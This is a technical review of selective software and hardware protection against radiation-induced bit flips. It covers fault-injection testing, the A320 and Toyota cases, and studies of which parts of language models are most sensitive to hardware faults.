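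A method called TRUMP can correct errors with only two copies of a variable. It stores the ordinary value x and a second value y, which should equal 3x. For a speed limit of 70, y is 210. If a fault changes x to 78, then 3x is 234 and no longer matches y. Since 210 is divisible by 3, the program treats y as correct and restores x to 210 ÷ 3 = 70. If the fault instead changes y to 218, which is not divisible by 3, the program keeps x and recalculates y. This works for any single flipped bit, because the flip adds or subtracts a power of two, and no power of two is a multiple of 3.

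TRUMP increased running time by only 36%, but it reduced silent corruptions only to 4.88%. It cannot protect values so large that tripling them would overflow the register, and many logical operations, such as a bitwise AND, do not preserve the factor of three. It may still suit a critical variable such as the speed limit, a small number that the program uses mainly in arithmetic and comparisons.

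*Timing-Fragility-Aware Selective Hardening of RISC-V Soft Processors on SRAM-Based FPGAs* (Darvishi, 2026) compared selective duplication with selective triplication in hardware, using a processor with the open RISC-V instruction set on a reconfigurable chip. Of the processor's five stages, Darvishi protected the two most sensitive to small timing delays, which perform calculations and access memory. With duplication, the processor flagged 82% of injected disturbances but corrected none by itself. With triplication, it corrected 75% and flagged another 18%, but needed about two and a half times as much additional circuitry and power. After flagging a disturbance, the processor could repeat the affected instruction, and recovery took fewer than nine clock cycles with either method. Triplication is therefore most valuable where even a brief interruption matters, or where there is no good copy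 of the inputs to retry from.

When none of these methods works, the system can enter a safe state. A train can brake to a halt, but a rocket in flight has no equivalent. Corigliano and colleagues tested REDDI on the flight software of a student-built rocket, which opens its parachutes when an algorithm estimates that the rocket has stopped climbing. They protected that algorithm and flipped bits in its memory during simulated flights. They ran 1,500 tests each on the unprotected and protected versions, and failures that could have prevented the parachutes from opening fell from 124 (8.27%) to 4 (0.27%). Processor use barely rose, from 12.80% to 12.81%.

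However, REDDI only detects errors, and Corigliano and colleagues leave recovery to future work. The protected software raised an alarm in 551 of the 1,500 tests. Since only 124 faults had caused such a failure in the unprotected version, more than 400 of these alarms were probably for errors that would have done no serious harm. If the software shut down the algorithm at every alarm and had no backup, the parachutes might fail to open in 37% of the tests, far more often than without protection. The drop to 0.27% therefore assumes that the software can respond to an alarm and still open the parachutes.

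Duplication often raises unnecessary alarms, because a mismatch triggers one whether or not the wrong value matters. In the tests by Nakka and colleagues, selective duplication flagged 48.5% of the harmless instruction errors and 93.8% of the harmless data errors. Retrying after such an alarm takes a fraction of a second, while stopping the train is much more disruptive, which is a good reason to retry first and stop only if the mismatch persists.

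### Detection and overhead together

The four studies of selective protection in the table counted different faults and different outcomes, so their percentages cannot be used to rank the methods. One of the studies, *Selective Duplication and Selective Comparison for Data Flow Error Detection* (Thati, Vankeirsbilck and colleagues, KU Leuven, 2019), compared three selective methods. The team's own method duplicates the longest path through a program and compares results only where other paths join it.

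| Study and method | Faults injected | Errors detected or remaining | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakka and colleagues: instructions feeding 50 critical variables | Wrong instruction results | Silent corruption in 0.9% of cases with any effect, against 25.5% unprotected and 0% with full duplication | 16.5% more running time, against 40.4% for full duplication |
| Corigliano and colleagues: critical functions in a set of six programs | Bit flips in registers and memory | 62 silent corruptions of critical programs in 50,000 tests, against 1,965 unprotected and 21 with full duplication | Critical programs took 1.9 to 3.0 times as long, about the same as with full duplication |
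| Thati and colleagues: longest path | Bit flips in registers | 2.3% silent corruption, against 5.3% and 7.1% for the other selective methods | 20.3% higher than for the other methods |
| Darvishi: two processor stages, duplicated | Timing and logic disturbances | 82% flagged | 23% more circuit area, 9% more power |
| Darvishi: two processor stages, triplicated | Timing and logic disturbances | 75% corrected, 18% flagged | 58% more circuit area, 22% more power |

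Nakka and colleagues describe the overhead of selective duplication in two incompatible ways. They write in their abstract that it has "about 59% less overhead" than full duplication, but in their introduction that it "incurs only 59% overhead". Their measurements support the abstract, with average overheads of 16.5% for selective duplication and 40.4% for full duplication. They also once give the saving as 53.1%, which does not match these averages. About half of the 16.5% came from the supporting hardware, which slowed the programs by about 8% before it duplicated anything.

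Nakka and colleagues report that selective duplication detects 97% of data errors and 87% of instruction errors, but these are shares of what full duplication detects. Of all the instruction errors that had any effect, selective duplication itself caught 62.5% and full duplication 71.2%. Many of the others caused an exception that the processor would detect anyway. When the researchers duplicated the same proportion of instructions at random, 7.9% of the instruction errors that had an effect silently corrupted the output, about four times as many as with their selection.

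REDDI's effectiveness depends heavily on what the developer marks as critical. When Corigliano and colleagues marked only the critical programs' global variables, which any part of a program can use, silent corruptions of those programs fell by 8%, from 1,965 to 1,809. Marking the critical functions instead reduced them by 97%. Most of the damaging errors presumably arose in temporary values inside the functions, so protecting a short list of named variables would have achieved little.

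REDDI saved almost no time on the critical programs. It saves time by leaving other code unprotected, so the saving depends on how much of the work is critical. In this set of programs, one critical program ran about ten times as long as any of the others, and protecting it slowed the whole system considerably. In the rocket, by contrast, the critical algorithm was a tiny part of the workload.

The count of 62 also makes the protected version look slightly better than it would be in space. Each test flipped one bit, however much memory the program used, but in space a program that uses more memory suffers more flips. If duplication doubled the memory, the 62 errors should be counted as 124 when compared with the original program's errors, which would still be a reduction of about 94%.

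The comparison by Thati and colleagues is harder to interpret. Across six small programs, their method duplicated 65% of the instructions, while the method with 5.3% silent corruption duplicated 44%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from protecting more code instead of selecting it better. They give no results for unprotected programs or for full duplication, so their data don't show what share of silent corruptions any of the three methods prevented.

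Darvishi disturbed signals inside the protected stages and stressed the processor's clock and voltage, but did not claim to have reproduced single-event upsets. The 82% is therefore not the share of all processor faults that selective duplication would catch, since a fault in one of the three unprotected stages could go unnoticed. Darvishi had also predicted that triplication in the two stages would require 25% to 35% more circuitry, but the finished design needed 58% more.

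## Testing whether the selection holds in use

Choosing critical variables means predicting which faults will do harm, so a test of the choice must be able to show that the prediction is wrong. If engineers inject faults only into the variables they have duplicated, almost every fault produces a mismatch and the score is high, but they learn nothing about the variables they left unprotected. In the earlier four-part example of selection within a budget, such a test of parts A and B would show nearly perfect coverage, even though part D, the source of most of the expected harm, had no protection.

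In a better test, engineers freeze the protected set before injecting any faults, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing which faults cause failures. They then inject faults wherever a real one could occur, including the unprotected variables, the duplicate copies, the code that compares them, and the saved backups. They also inject the same faults into an unprotected version of the program to measure what share of failures the protection prevents.

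The test inputs need to differ from those the engineers used to make the selection. For the train program, they might include a run close to the speed limit, a sudden reduction in the limit for track works, and a restart after a power failure. Each run must also last long enough for the damage to show, because a corrupted speed limit looks harmless until the train speeds up.

The last step is to sort the outcomes by harm, so that the test measures coverage of dangerous faults as well as coverage of all faults. For the train program, this means keeping a separate count of the faults that let the train exceed its limit, and treating an alarm as a success only if the brakes come on in time.

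### Protection chosen on one input

Changing the inputs can make a large difference. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Silent Data Corruptions in HPC Applications across Multiple Program Inputs*, studied 11 programs of the kind run on supercomputers, including a Fourier transform, a clustering algorithm and a graph search. They injected 100 faults into each instruction to estimate the risks, using the one "reference" input supplied with each program. They then chose which instructions to duplicate with the usual knapsack calculation, limiting duplication to 30%, 50% or 70% of the instructions executed. Finally, they ran the protected programs on randomly generated inputs (30 per program in one passage of the paper, 50 in another) and injected 1,000 single-bit faults for each input.

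Average coverage of silent corruptions fell from 96.12% to 58.76%. The second figure is probably an average of the worst results for each program, not an average over all inputs. Only 37.58% of the inputs fell short of the expected coverage, so even if all of those had lost all their protection, the average over all inputs could hardly have dropped by 37 percentage points. A worst-case average would still be the relevant figure for a safety-critical program that might one day receive its worst input.

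The results varied widely between programs. In two programs that solve systems of equations, coverage was at least as high as expected for every input at every budget. In the clustering program, coverage ranged from 0% to 100% across inputs at each of the three budgets. In a program that simulates neutrons in a reactor, the selection made with a 50% budget was expected to catch every silent corruption, but on one input it caught only 2.17%.

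Huang and colleagues traced at least 97% of the lost coverage to what they call "incubative" instructions, which look harmless on some inputs but cause silent corruptions on others. They define an instruction as incubative if the measured benefit of protecting it is in the lowest 1% for one input but outside the lowest 30% for another. On average, 15.79% of a program's instructions met this definition.

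One example is a comparison in the Fourier transform, which tests whether a stored 64-bit number is less than 50. With the reference input, the number is slightly below zero. If it is −3, only a flip of the sign bit can push it above 50, so a fault there almost never matters. With another input, the number is slightly above zero. If it is 20, flipping any of 58 of the 64 bits raises it above 50 and makes the program take the wrong branch. The measured probability of silent corruption was close to 0% for the first input and 17% for the second. Faults in the train's speed limit could look equally harmless if the train ran at 30 in every test.

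A larger budget sometimes reduced coverage. In a program that finds the nearest neighbours of a data point, the lowest coverage on any input fell from 61.45% to 38.33% when the budget rose from 50% to 70%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to incubative instructions but don't explain the mechanism. The reason may be that the knapsack calculation can select a different set of instructions under a larger budget instead of adding to the old one. Suppose that P, Q and R take 20%, 30% and 40% of the running time and have measured benefits of 1, 10 and 10.5. With a budget of 50%, the best choice is P and Q. With 70%, it is Q and R, so P loses its protection. If P is incubative, the selection made with the smaller budget will be safer on the inputs where P matters.

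Their remedy, MINPSID, searches for inputs that expose these instructions before making the selection. It changes and recombines inputs, keeping those that make the program execute its blocks of code in proportions unlike any seen before. It then injects faults into every instruction on each new input, and stops when it finds no more incubative instructions. Finally, it assigns each incubative instruction the highest benefit measured on any input and repeats the knapsack calculation with these more cautious figures.

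By the team's measure, MINPSID removed 97% of the coverage loss. In a program that aligns DNA sequences, the lowest coverage with a 30% budget rose from 0% to 64.91%. The lowest coverage increased with the budget in every program. The analysis took about 64 minutes per program instead of four, but it runs only once, before deployment.

With MINPSID, the share of inputs that fell short of the expected coverage dropped from 37.58% to 8.36%. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because MINPSID usually predicts lower coverage, and a lower target is easier to meet. With a 70% budget, the clustering program still missed its target on 52% of inputs. On real data sets for the clustering and graph-search programs, the share of inputs that fell short dropped from 65.56% to 16.67%.

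These tests covered errors in calculation, on the assumption that error-correcting memory would handle the rest. They counted every silent corruption equally, whereas a search aimed at safety would look for inputs on which a fault causes a serious failure. Such inputs may be much rarer than those on which a fault changes the output.

### How many trials a safety claim needs

Even a test with no failures leaves some risk unmeasured. If n independent trials produce no misses, the highest miss rate p that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

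(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent trials produce no misses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is close to 3/n for large n. A thousand trials without a miss are thus consistent with a miss rate of up to about 0.3%. Supporting a claim that the rate is no more than 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without a miss, or about 47,000 if one miss occurs.

If a claim is about the share of harmful faults that the protection misses, flips that would have been harmless without protection do not count as trials. In the unprotected microcontroller that Baroffio, Reghenzani and Fornaciari tested, 0.63% of random flips silently corrupted the output. At that rate, collecting 30,000 relevant faults would take nearly five million injections. Testers can save effort by concentrating on sensitive locations, but they must then weight the results to reflect how often real faults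 strike each one.

The trials must also use independently chosen inputs. Testers who inject 30,000 flips during one simulated journey learn a lot about that journey and very little about others. If coverage is satisfactory on 50 randomly chosen inputs, it could still be unsatisfactory on up to 5.8% of all inputs, however many faults the testers injected into each. And if the sample contains no steep descents or power failures, more runs on it will not show how the protection behaves in those conditions.

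Certification makes the problem harder. For airliners, the conventional target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by flying would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. Fault injection takes less time because testers don't have to wait for faults to occur. If a computer suffers one upset every 100,000 hours, it can meet the target only if no more than one upset in 10,000 leads to catastrophe. Demonstrating that takes about 30,000 fault-injection trials without a catastrophe. This method depends on knowing the real rate of upsets and on injecting faults that resemble them.

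### What radiation adds to simulated bit flips

Software can inject faults only where it has access, and those faults follow the pattern the tester assumed. Exposing the chip to radiation removes both restrictions. Baroffio, López and colleagues, in *Laser and Radiation Testing of Compiler-based Protection for Multi-Bit Upsets*, tested ASPIS this way, the duplicating compiler that had performed well against simulated single-bit flips. At a European Space Agency laboratory, they removed the plastic casing from a microcontroller and fired a laser at its memory. In a separate test, they exposed the chip to californium-252, a radioactive source.

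The results contradicted the single-bit assumption. Each laser shot flipped between one and eight bits, averaging 4.5, and californium particles also upset several memory cells at once. Neighbouring words in this memory are laid out so that one particle can flip the same bit in both. ASPIS had been placing each variable next to its duplicate, so a single particle could corrupt both copies identically, and the comparison would miss the error. In the train program, one particle could change both copies of the limit from 70 to 198.

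The team changed the compiler so that it stored all the original variables first and all the duplicates after them. In a program that computes cryptographic checksums, the laser caused silent corruptions in 2.305% of unprotected runs, 0.196% of protected runs with the old layout and 0.038% with the new one. The new layout made no clear difference in matrix multiplication, where each matrix is so large that its copy was already some distance away. In a navigation program, silent corruptions were slightly more common with the new layout (0.109% against 0.084%). The difference is small enough to be chance, but the researchers suspect that the new layout made the compiler move more temporary values from registers into memory, where some duplicates again ended up side by side.

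The californium test exposed the processor as well as the memory. Per flipped bit, it silently corrupted the protected programs 2.5 to 3 times as often as the laser test did. A test confined to memory would therefore have made the protection look better than it was. The experiment also tested recovery, using a version of FreeRTOS that could restart an important task after an alarm. The system avoided downtime in just over 40% of the errors that ASPIS detected, and could not recover from the rest.

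In radiation tests, testers cannot choose the target precisely or repeat a fault exactly, and to collect enough data they use far more radiation than the device would normally receive. Under californium, runs of the FreeRTOS workload averaged 18 flipped bits each, so separate particles could damage both copies of a variable within 1.5 seconds. The team exposed only protected programs to californium, so that test cannot show what share of corruptions the protection prevented.

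Californium mostly emits alpha particles, which makes it a good stand-in for radioactive impurities in a chip's packaging. Neutrons are the main threat to aircraft electronics, but Baroffio and colleagues leave tests with accelerator beams of neutrons, protons and heavy ions to future work. They know of only one comparable compiler, COAST, that had been tested in a neutron beam. With triplication, it increased the number of correct matrix multiplications per failure by a factor of 7.1. It is probably best to use simulated faults first, to cover many locations and inputs, and then radiation, to check whether the simulated faults were the right kind.

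### The A320 upset of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet on its way from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The plane lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines to change the software on thousands of aircraft before their next flight, and many news reports blamed the Sun for the incident.

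The official findings are narrower. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's account, reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), Airbus's preliminary assessment identified the software design of the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) as a "possible contributing factor". *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), adds that the nose-down movement lasted four to five seconds and probably happened while control was switching between ELACs.

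European and American regulators ordered airlines to remove version L104 of the software. They warned that a malfunction could move the elevators violently enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft of the affected models might need the change. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still described an ELAC malfunction only as a possible factor. Neither the directives nor the Safety Board's account mentions radiation.

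That explanation comes from the manufacturer, Airbus, which announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls (Airbus, 2025). Its technical notice to airlines, *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), stated that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran L104 and that earlier software was unaffected.

Specialists in space weather doubt that solar radiation was the cause. In *Expert comment*, Ryden and Dyer (2025) point out that radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal that day. A large increase came on 11 November, nearly two weeks after the flight. SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, also found no solar particle storm in progress and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system a more likely cause (*Single Event Upset*).

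The evidence that any particle caused the fault is indirect. According to SIDC, Airbus tried many scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a single-event upset. Elimination is a reasonable way to investigate a fault that leaves no damage, but it depends on the list of scenarios being complete. The physicist Matthew Owens told the BBC, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*, that neutrons leave no trace, so nobody can be sure that one caused the incident. A bit flip therefore plausibly explains the incident, though an intense burst of solar radiation on the day of the flight does not explain it well.

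Whichever particle was responsible, if any, Airbus found that new software had made existing hardware vulnerable. Testing the old version would not have revealed the problem, so engineers need to repeat their fault-injection tests whenever the software changes. Airbus has not published the technical details, but Daniels (2026) guesses in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that the software kept no spare copies of the function's critical data. Airbus told the BBC that its software fix refreshes the corrupted value so rapidly that the error has no time to affect the controls. Frequent new readings from the speed sensor have the same effect in the train program.

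Daniels, who helped write the landing-gear software for the Airbus A380, describes how selective hardening works in a certified aircraft. The developers used a hazard analysis to identify the critical data and kept three copies of each item, one of them with every bit inverted. If an upset damaged one copy, the software restored it from the others and logged the event. The main defence was the landing gear's redundant computers.

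Guidance for aviation software recommends similar measures, including triple copies of critical values, repeated calculations, and regular checksums of important memory. Daniels presents these as a list of techniques, with no required level of coverage. L104 was already flying on a large part of the A320 fleet when the problem appeared, so certification had not prevented it. Ryden and Dyer add that avionics standards do not adequately address increases in radiation caused by space weather. They modelled the November peak at almost ten times the normal level at cruising altitude. If upsets became ten times as frequent, a computer normally allowed one catastrophe in 10,000 upsets could be allowed only one in 100,000 during the storm. Supporting a claim that it met this stricter limit would take about 300,000 trials without a catastrophe.

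### Toyota's throttle software

The dispute over Toyota's throttle software concerned data the designers had left unprotected. In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a 2007 crash in which a 2005 Camry sped out of control, killing the passenger and injuring the driver. The plaintiffs' main software witness was Michael Barr, an engineer who had spent many months examining the car's source code.

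Barr testified that Toyota had used a form of selective hardening, keeping second copies of many critical variables but not of some of the operating system's internal data, including the records that determine which tasks run. One flipped bit in those records could stop a task that calculated the throttle opening, and the throttle could then stay open after the driver released the accelerator. That task also ran several of the safety checks that might have detected the failure. In tests on Camrys, deliberately changing such a bit did stop the task.

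Two years earlier, NASA engineers had studied Toyota's throttle system for the US government. They found no electronic fault that explained the reports of large, unintended acceleration, but cautioned that this did not rule one out. According to Barr, Toyota had told NASA that the main processor's memory had error correction, but the 2005 Camry's did not. If he is right, NASA's conclusions about memory errors do not apply to the car in the trial. The rest of its investigation, which covered sensors, wiring and electromagnetic interference, is unaffected.

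Toyota blamed driver error, and critics object that the testimony established a possible cause without showing that the fault had occurred in this car. A flipped bit in working memory disappears when the power goes off, so examining the wreck could not have shown whether one had occurred. The tests also used a bit that the experts already knew would stop the task, so they could not measure how often a random fault would do the same.

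The testimony therefore gives good reason to protect the operating system's data, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause of the crash. Random fault injection across the car's whole memory could have exposed the gap during development, because it does not depend on anyone's list of critical variables. It would also have given an estimate of how often a random flip leaves the throttle open. Predicting the number of crashes would also require knowing how often flips occur in real cars.

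## Finding the most fault-sensitive parts of a language model

A language model's weights have no labels, so most of what researchers know about its sensitive parts comes from fault injection. *Not All Errors Are Equal*, in which Huang and colleagues describe their fault injector LLMFI, gives one of the most detailed rankings of those parts.

### How LLMFI works

The user of LLMFI chooses the kind of fault (a flipped bit in an activation or in a weight), where in the model it occurs, and when. LLMFI then runs the model on a question and flips the bit. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so two runs can differ without any fault. Huang and colleagues therefore made the model always pick the highest-scoring token, so any change in the answer must come from the fault.

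They divide answer generation into three stages. In prefill, the model processes the prompt and fills the key-value cache. In the first-token stage, it processes the last token of the prompt and produces the first token of the answer. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time.

The main tests covered three open models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, a chat model from DeepSeek, and Google's Gemma-7B. Nine of the 13 question sets were multiple choice, two contained maths problems and two contained programming tasks. For every question, stage and type of fault, the team flipped one bit at each of ten random places inside the Transformer blocks, the stack of near-identical units that make up most of the model.

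The largest average loss of accuracy was 4.2 percentage points on the multiple-choice reasoning tasks, for BoolQ's yes/no questions, and 5.0 points on HumanEval's programming tasks, from 42.4% to 37.4%. Every run contained a fault, so the models tolerated most of them. The losses are net figures, since a fault occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. Faults had almost no measurable effect where a model did little better than guessing, as on some questions in less common languages, because there was little accuracy to lose.

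Error-correcting memory would repair most single bit flips in stored weights, so the team also tried two flips in the same weight. Phi's average accuracy over the 13 tasks works out at 65.5% without faults. It fell to 64.0% with one flip and 61.9% with two, so the second flip more than doubled the drop in accuracy.

### Where faults did the most damage

The table shows how Phi's accuracy depended on the place and time of the fault. ARC is a set of school science questions.

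| Fault | Questions | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in a random block, prefill | BoolQ | 84.00% | 82.71% |
| Activation in a random block, first token | BoolQ | 84.00% | 79.35% |
| Activation in one of the first 29 blocks, first token | ARC | 85.20% | 81.26–82.21% |
| Activation in one of the last 3 blocks, first token | ARC | 85.20% | 80.16–80.39% |
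| Activation in the last block's down-projection | BoolQ | 84.00% | 76.78% |
| Top exponent bit of an activation, prefill | BoolQ | 84.00% | 62.79% |
| Key-value cache, layer 8 | ARC | 85.20% | 82.50% |
| Key-value cache, layer 9 | ARC | 85.20% | 73.33% |

The first token is fragile in these tests mainly because it is the answer. When a model has to reply "yes" or "no", an error while it computes that word can't be corrected later, and an error after that doesn't affect the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems for which the model writes out its reasoning, Phi's accuracy with activation faults was 82.9% whichever of the three stages they occurred in, compared with 83.0% without faults. The first token did matter on HumanEval, perhaps because it sets the direction of the whole program.

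Some later tokens matter too. In one maths problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step between the 4th and the 64th. Faults at most of these steps hardly affected the result, but faults at two of them lowered accuracy by up to 10%. They suspect these two steps produce the numbers used in the calculation, and leave finding such tokens in advance to future work.

A weight corrupted from the start usually does more damage than a corrupted activation. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, traced the reason in a study with more than 13 million fault injections. The model applies each weight to every token it processes, so one wrong weight puts an error into the results for all of them. A wrong activation belongs to a single token, and the next normalisation step, which rescales the numbers to a standard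 size, often shrinks the error before it can spread. Their largest loss, 13.09% of the fault-free score, came from flipping two bits of a weight in Qwen2.5-7B while it solved maths problems. In LLMFI's first-token tests, weight faults did less harm than activation faults on multiple-choice questions, but the weight was corrupted only after the model had processed the rest of the prompt correctly.

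Faults in late blocks do slightly more damage than faults in early ones. Each block adds its results to a running list of numbers that passes through the whole model. Huang and colleagues argue that later blocks dilute and rescale an early error, while an error in the last three or four blocks reaches the answer before anything can correct it. In Phi, however, a fault in the first 29 blocks lowered the ARC score by 3 to 4 points, and a fault in the last three lowered it by only 1 to 2 points more, so protecting only the last blocks would leave most of the loss in place.

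Differences within a block are larger. Each block contains a part that expands a token's list of numbers (in Phi, from 3,072 to 16,384), processes the longer list, and compresses it again. In all three models, the compressing step, called the down-projection, was the most fragile component of the last block, and faults there lowered BoolQ scores by 7 to 10 points. The expanding step was the most robust. Huang and colleagues explain that expansion spreads an error over many numbers, while compression concentrates it.

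That explanation does not fit the experiment well. LLMFI flips an activation just after the component computes it, so a fault in the down-projection's output occurs after the compression. A simpler explanation may be that this output goes straight into the running list, and in the last block almost nothing follows it, while an error in the expanded list still has to pass through the rest of the block. Repeating the comparison in an early block would help separate the two explanations.

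The key-value cache was fairly robust overall, with faults lowering ARC scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points, but sensitivity varied widely between layers. If faults strike all 32 layers equally, layer 9 alone would account for about half of Phi's total loss from cache faults. Huang and colleagues suggest that layer 9 gathers information from the whole prompt and layer 8 does not, though they have not tested this. Layer 9 would be a good target for selective protection, except that the sensitive layers differ between tasks and models.

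### The expert router

Some models are "mixtures of experts", whose blocks contain several alternative sub-networks, the experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. Huang and colleagues report that a single error in the router can change which experts it chooses and severely degrade the output. Since the router holds less than 0.1% of the weights, such faults should be rare, and protecting it should add little overhead.

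In a translation task, Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in a router weight. The choice of experts changed in 78.6% of trials, and in 47.4% of those at least one word of the translation changed. The two scores for translation quality fell by only 2.1% and 1.8%, close to the average loss of 2.28% across all their main experiments. The router is therefore very sensitive when judged by changes in expert choice, but fairly ordinary when judged by translation quality. The substitute experts often seem to work nearly as well as the original ones.

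The two teams disagree about whether mixtures of experts are more robust overall. In LLMFI's tests, a weight fault during prefill lowered the ARC score of a 42-billion-weight mixture version of Phi by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for the ordinary version. Huang and colleagues attribute this to idle experts, whose faulty weights the model never uses. Sun and colleagues found their mixture slightly more fragile on multiple-choice questions but more robust when it wrote longer texts. In their model, each token uses two of eight experts, so about a quarter of the prompt's tokens pass through any given expert. A faulty expert is therefore seldom idle for a whole prompt, and its errors can cause routers in later blocks to select the wrong experts. The teams also used different models and flipped different numbers of bits, so neither result shows whether mixtures in general are more robust.

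### Bit positions and number formats

Most of the damage comes from a single bit. LLMFI's main tests used float16, a format with one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten bits for the digits. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. On BoolQ, flips of the top exponent bit cost Phi 21.2 points. One random flip in 16 hits that bit, which gives an expected loss of 21.2 ÷ 16 ≈ 1.3 points. The measured loss from random flips at the same stage was also 1.3 points, so the other 15 bits may contribute very little. (The published range for those other bits runs from 80.46% to 92.89%. The upper figure is well above the fault-free accuracy and may be a misprint.)

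The number format therefore matters as much as the location. Both teams found float16 the most robust of the floating-point formats, followed by float32 and then bfloat16. Float32 and bfloat16 have eight exponent bits and can represent numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸, so a flip can produce a far larger error than in float16, whose maximum is 65,504. Float32 is more robust than bfloat16 because its top exponent bit is one of 32 bits rather than one of 16, so a random flip is half as likely to hit it.

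Integers are even more robust, because an 8-bit integer has no exponent and a flip can change it by at most about half its range. When Sun and colleagues stored the weights of Qwen2.5-7B as 4-bit or 8-bit integers, the model kept nearly 100% of its accuracy despite two flipped bits in a weight. These formats also need scaling factors, each shared by many weights, so a flip in a scaling factor could do more damage than a flip in a single weight.

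The same pattern appears in training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes faults in a 60-million-weight model during 1,000 training steps. Only faults in bits 10 to 14 and 26 to 30 of a 32-bit register had a measurable effect, and those in the higher bits of each group turned the model's error score into "not a number". These positions match the exponents of two 16-bit numbers stored side by side.

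### A different ranking from faults in GPU instructions

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the GPU's registers while individual instructions ran, which can corrupt a memory address as well as a number. They tested six small models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights. With one flip per run, roughly 15% to 30% of runs crashed, hung or gave a wrong result. Over 90% of the crashes and hangs came from illegal memory accesses, which LLMFI cannot produce because it changes only weights and activations.

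Silent corruptions, by contrast, came mostly from wrong numbers, which caused 178 of the 200 that the team examined. Wrong addresses caused the other 22. Bit 30, the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number, was again the worst. Flipping it silently corrupted the output in about 24% of runs for some models, compared with less than 1% for the low bits. The team tested every fourth bit up to 28, then bits 30 and 31, so they never tested bit 14, which would be just as dangerous in a register holding two 16-bit numbers.

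To rank the model's components, Chai and colleagues compared each component's output with a fault-free run. They then calculated

vulnerability = wrong final outputs ÷ cases in which the component's output deviated

The output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, was the most vulnerable part of every model. In the smallest Qwen3 model, its vulnerability was above 0.18. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, and the expand-and-compress part of the block had vulnerabilities of about 0.03 to 0.06. Normalisation was the most robust, generally below 0.02.

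LLMFI injected faults only at random locations inside the Transformer blocks, so it could not have found the output layer fragile. The two results are compatible, since both show high sensitivity near the end of the calculation, where few later operations remain that could mask an error.

The vulnerability formula also leaves out how often faults strike each component, which is the difference between hᵢ, the harm per fault, and λᵢhᵢ. Based on published dimensions, the output layer of the smallest Qwen3 model has 151,936 × 1,024 weights, about 26% of the model's total. The share is about 12% in the 3.2-billion-weight Llama model and tends to fall further as models grow. In a very large model, the output layer could be the most vulnerable component per error and still cause only a small share of all wrong answers from weight faults, because few of those faults would strike it.

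Normalisation probably ranks differently because the types of fault differ. LLMFI rates it as only moderately robust, but flips a bit in the output of a normalisation step, when the step can no longer correct the error. An instruction-level fault can occur during the step, before the rescaling, which may then remove much of the error.

The studies also disagree about early layers. Chai and colleagues found that deviations in the first layer of the larger Llama model led to wrong outputs almost 30% of the time, and they saw other peaks in the middle of some models. In LLMFI's comparison of blocks, the fault occurred after the model had processed nearly the whole prompt, so an error in an early block affected one token, and later blocks could still use a correct cache. A fault in an early layer during prefill can damage the representation of the whole prompt.

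Evidence from much cruder damage also supports the idea that a model's first and last layers are the most sensitive. In *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, researchers deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72–95% of their original next-token prediction accuracy, and changes to the first and last layers did the most harm. This agreement is only suggestive, because the experiment removes what a layer contributes, whereas a flipped exponent bit adds a huge wrong number.

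Larger models are not reliably less vulnerable to faults. In Chai and colleagues' tests, the components of the larger GPT-2 and Qwen3 models were less vulnerable than those of the smaller ones, but the larger Llama model was about 15% more vulnerable. Sun and colleagues found no clear trend among Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. A ranking of the most sensitive parts of a small model therefore needs to be checked on the model that an operator will use.

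### A few neurons that the whole model needs

The most striking evidence that a small set of neurons is critical comes from *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), where a neuron is one number in a layer's output. The team added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their values changed. They set the top-ranked neurons to zero, one after another, until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between.

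In 21 models, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. Zeroing three of the 1.1 billion neurons in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from 10 to about 22,000 and reduced its score on seven benchmarks to zero. (The abstract attributes a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-weight model, but the results show that figure for the much smaller Gemma-7B.) Most of the critical neurons were in down-projections near the beginning or end of the model. Each model's critical neurons were the same whatever text or language the team used, and stayed the same after further training. This stability would help selective hardening, since the protected set would not need to change with the input.

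A small Llama model has four of these neurons, and they matter only as a group. Zeroing all four raised the model's perplexity from 18 to 1.6 million, but zeroing any three raised it to at most 25, and any one to at most 18.5. Qin and colleagues summarise earlier work on "super weights", which found that changing even one weight in a down-projection can do serious damage, though they describe the effect as a loss of accuracy rather than a complete collapse.

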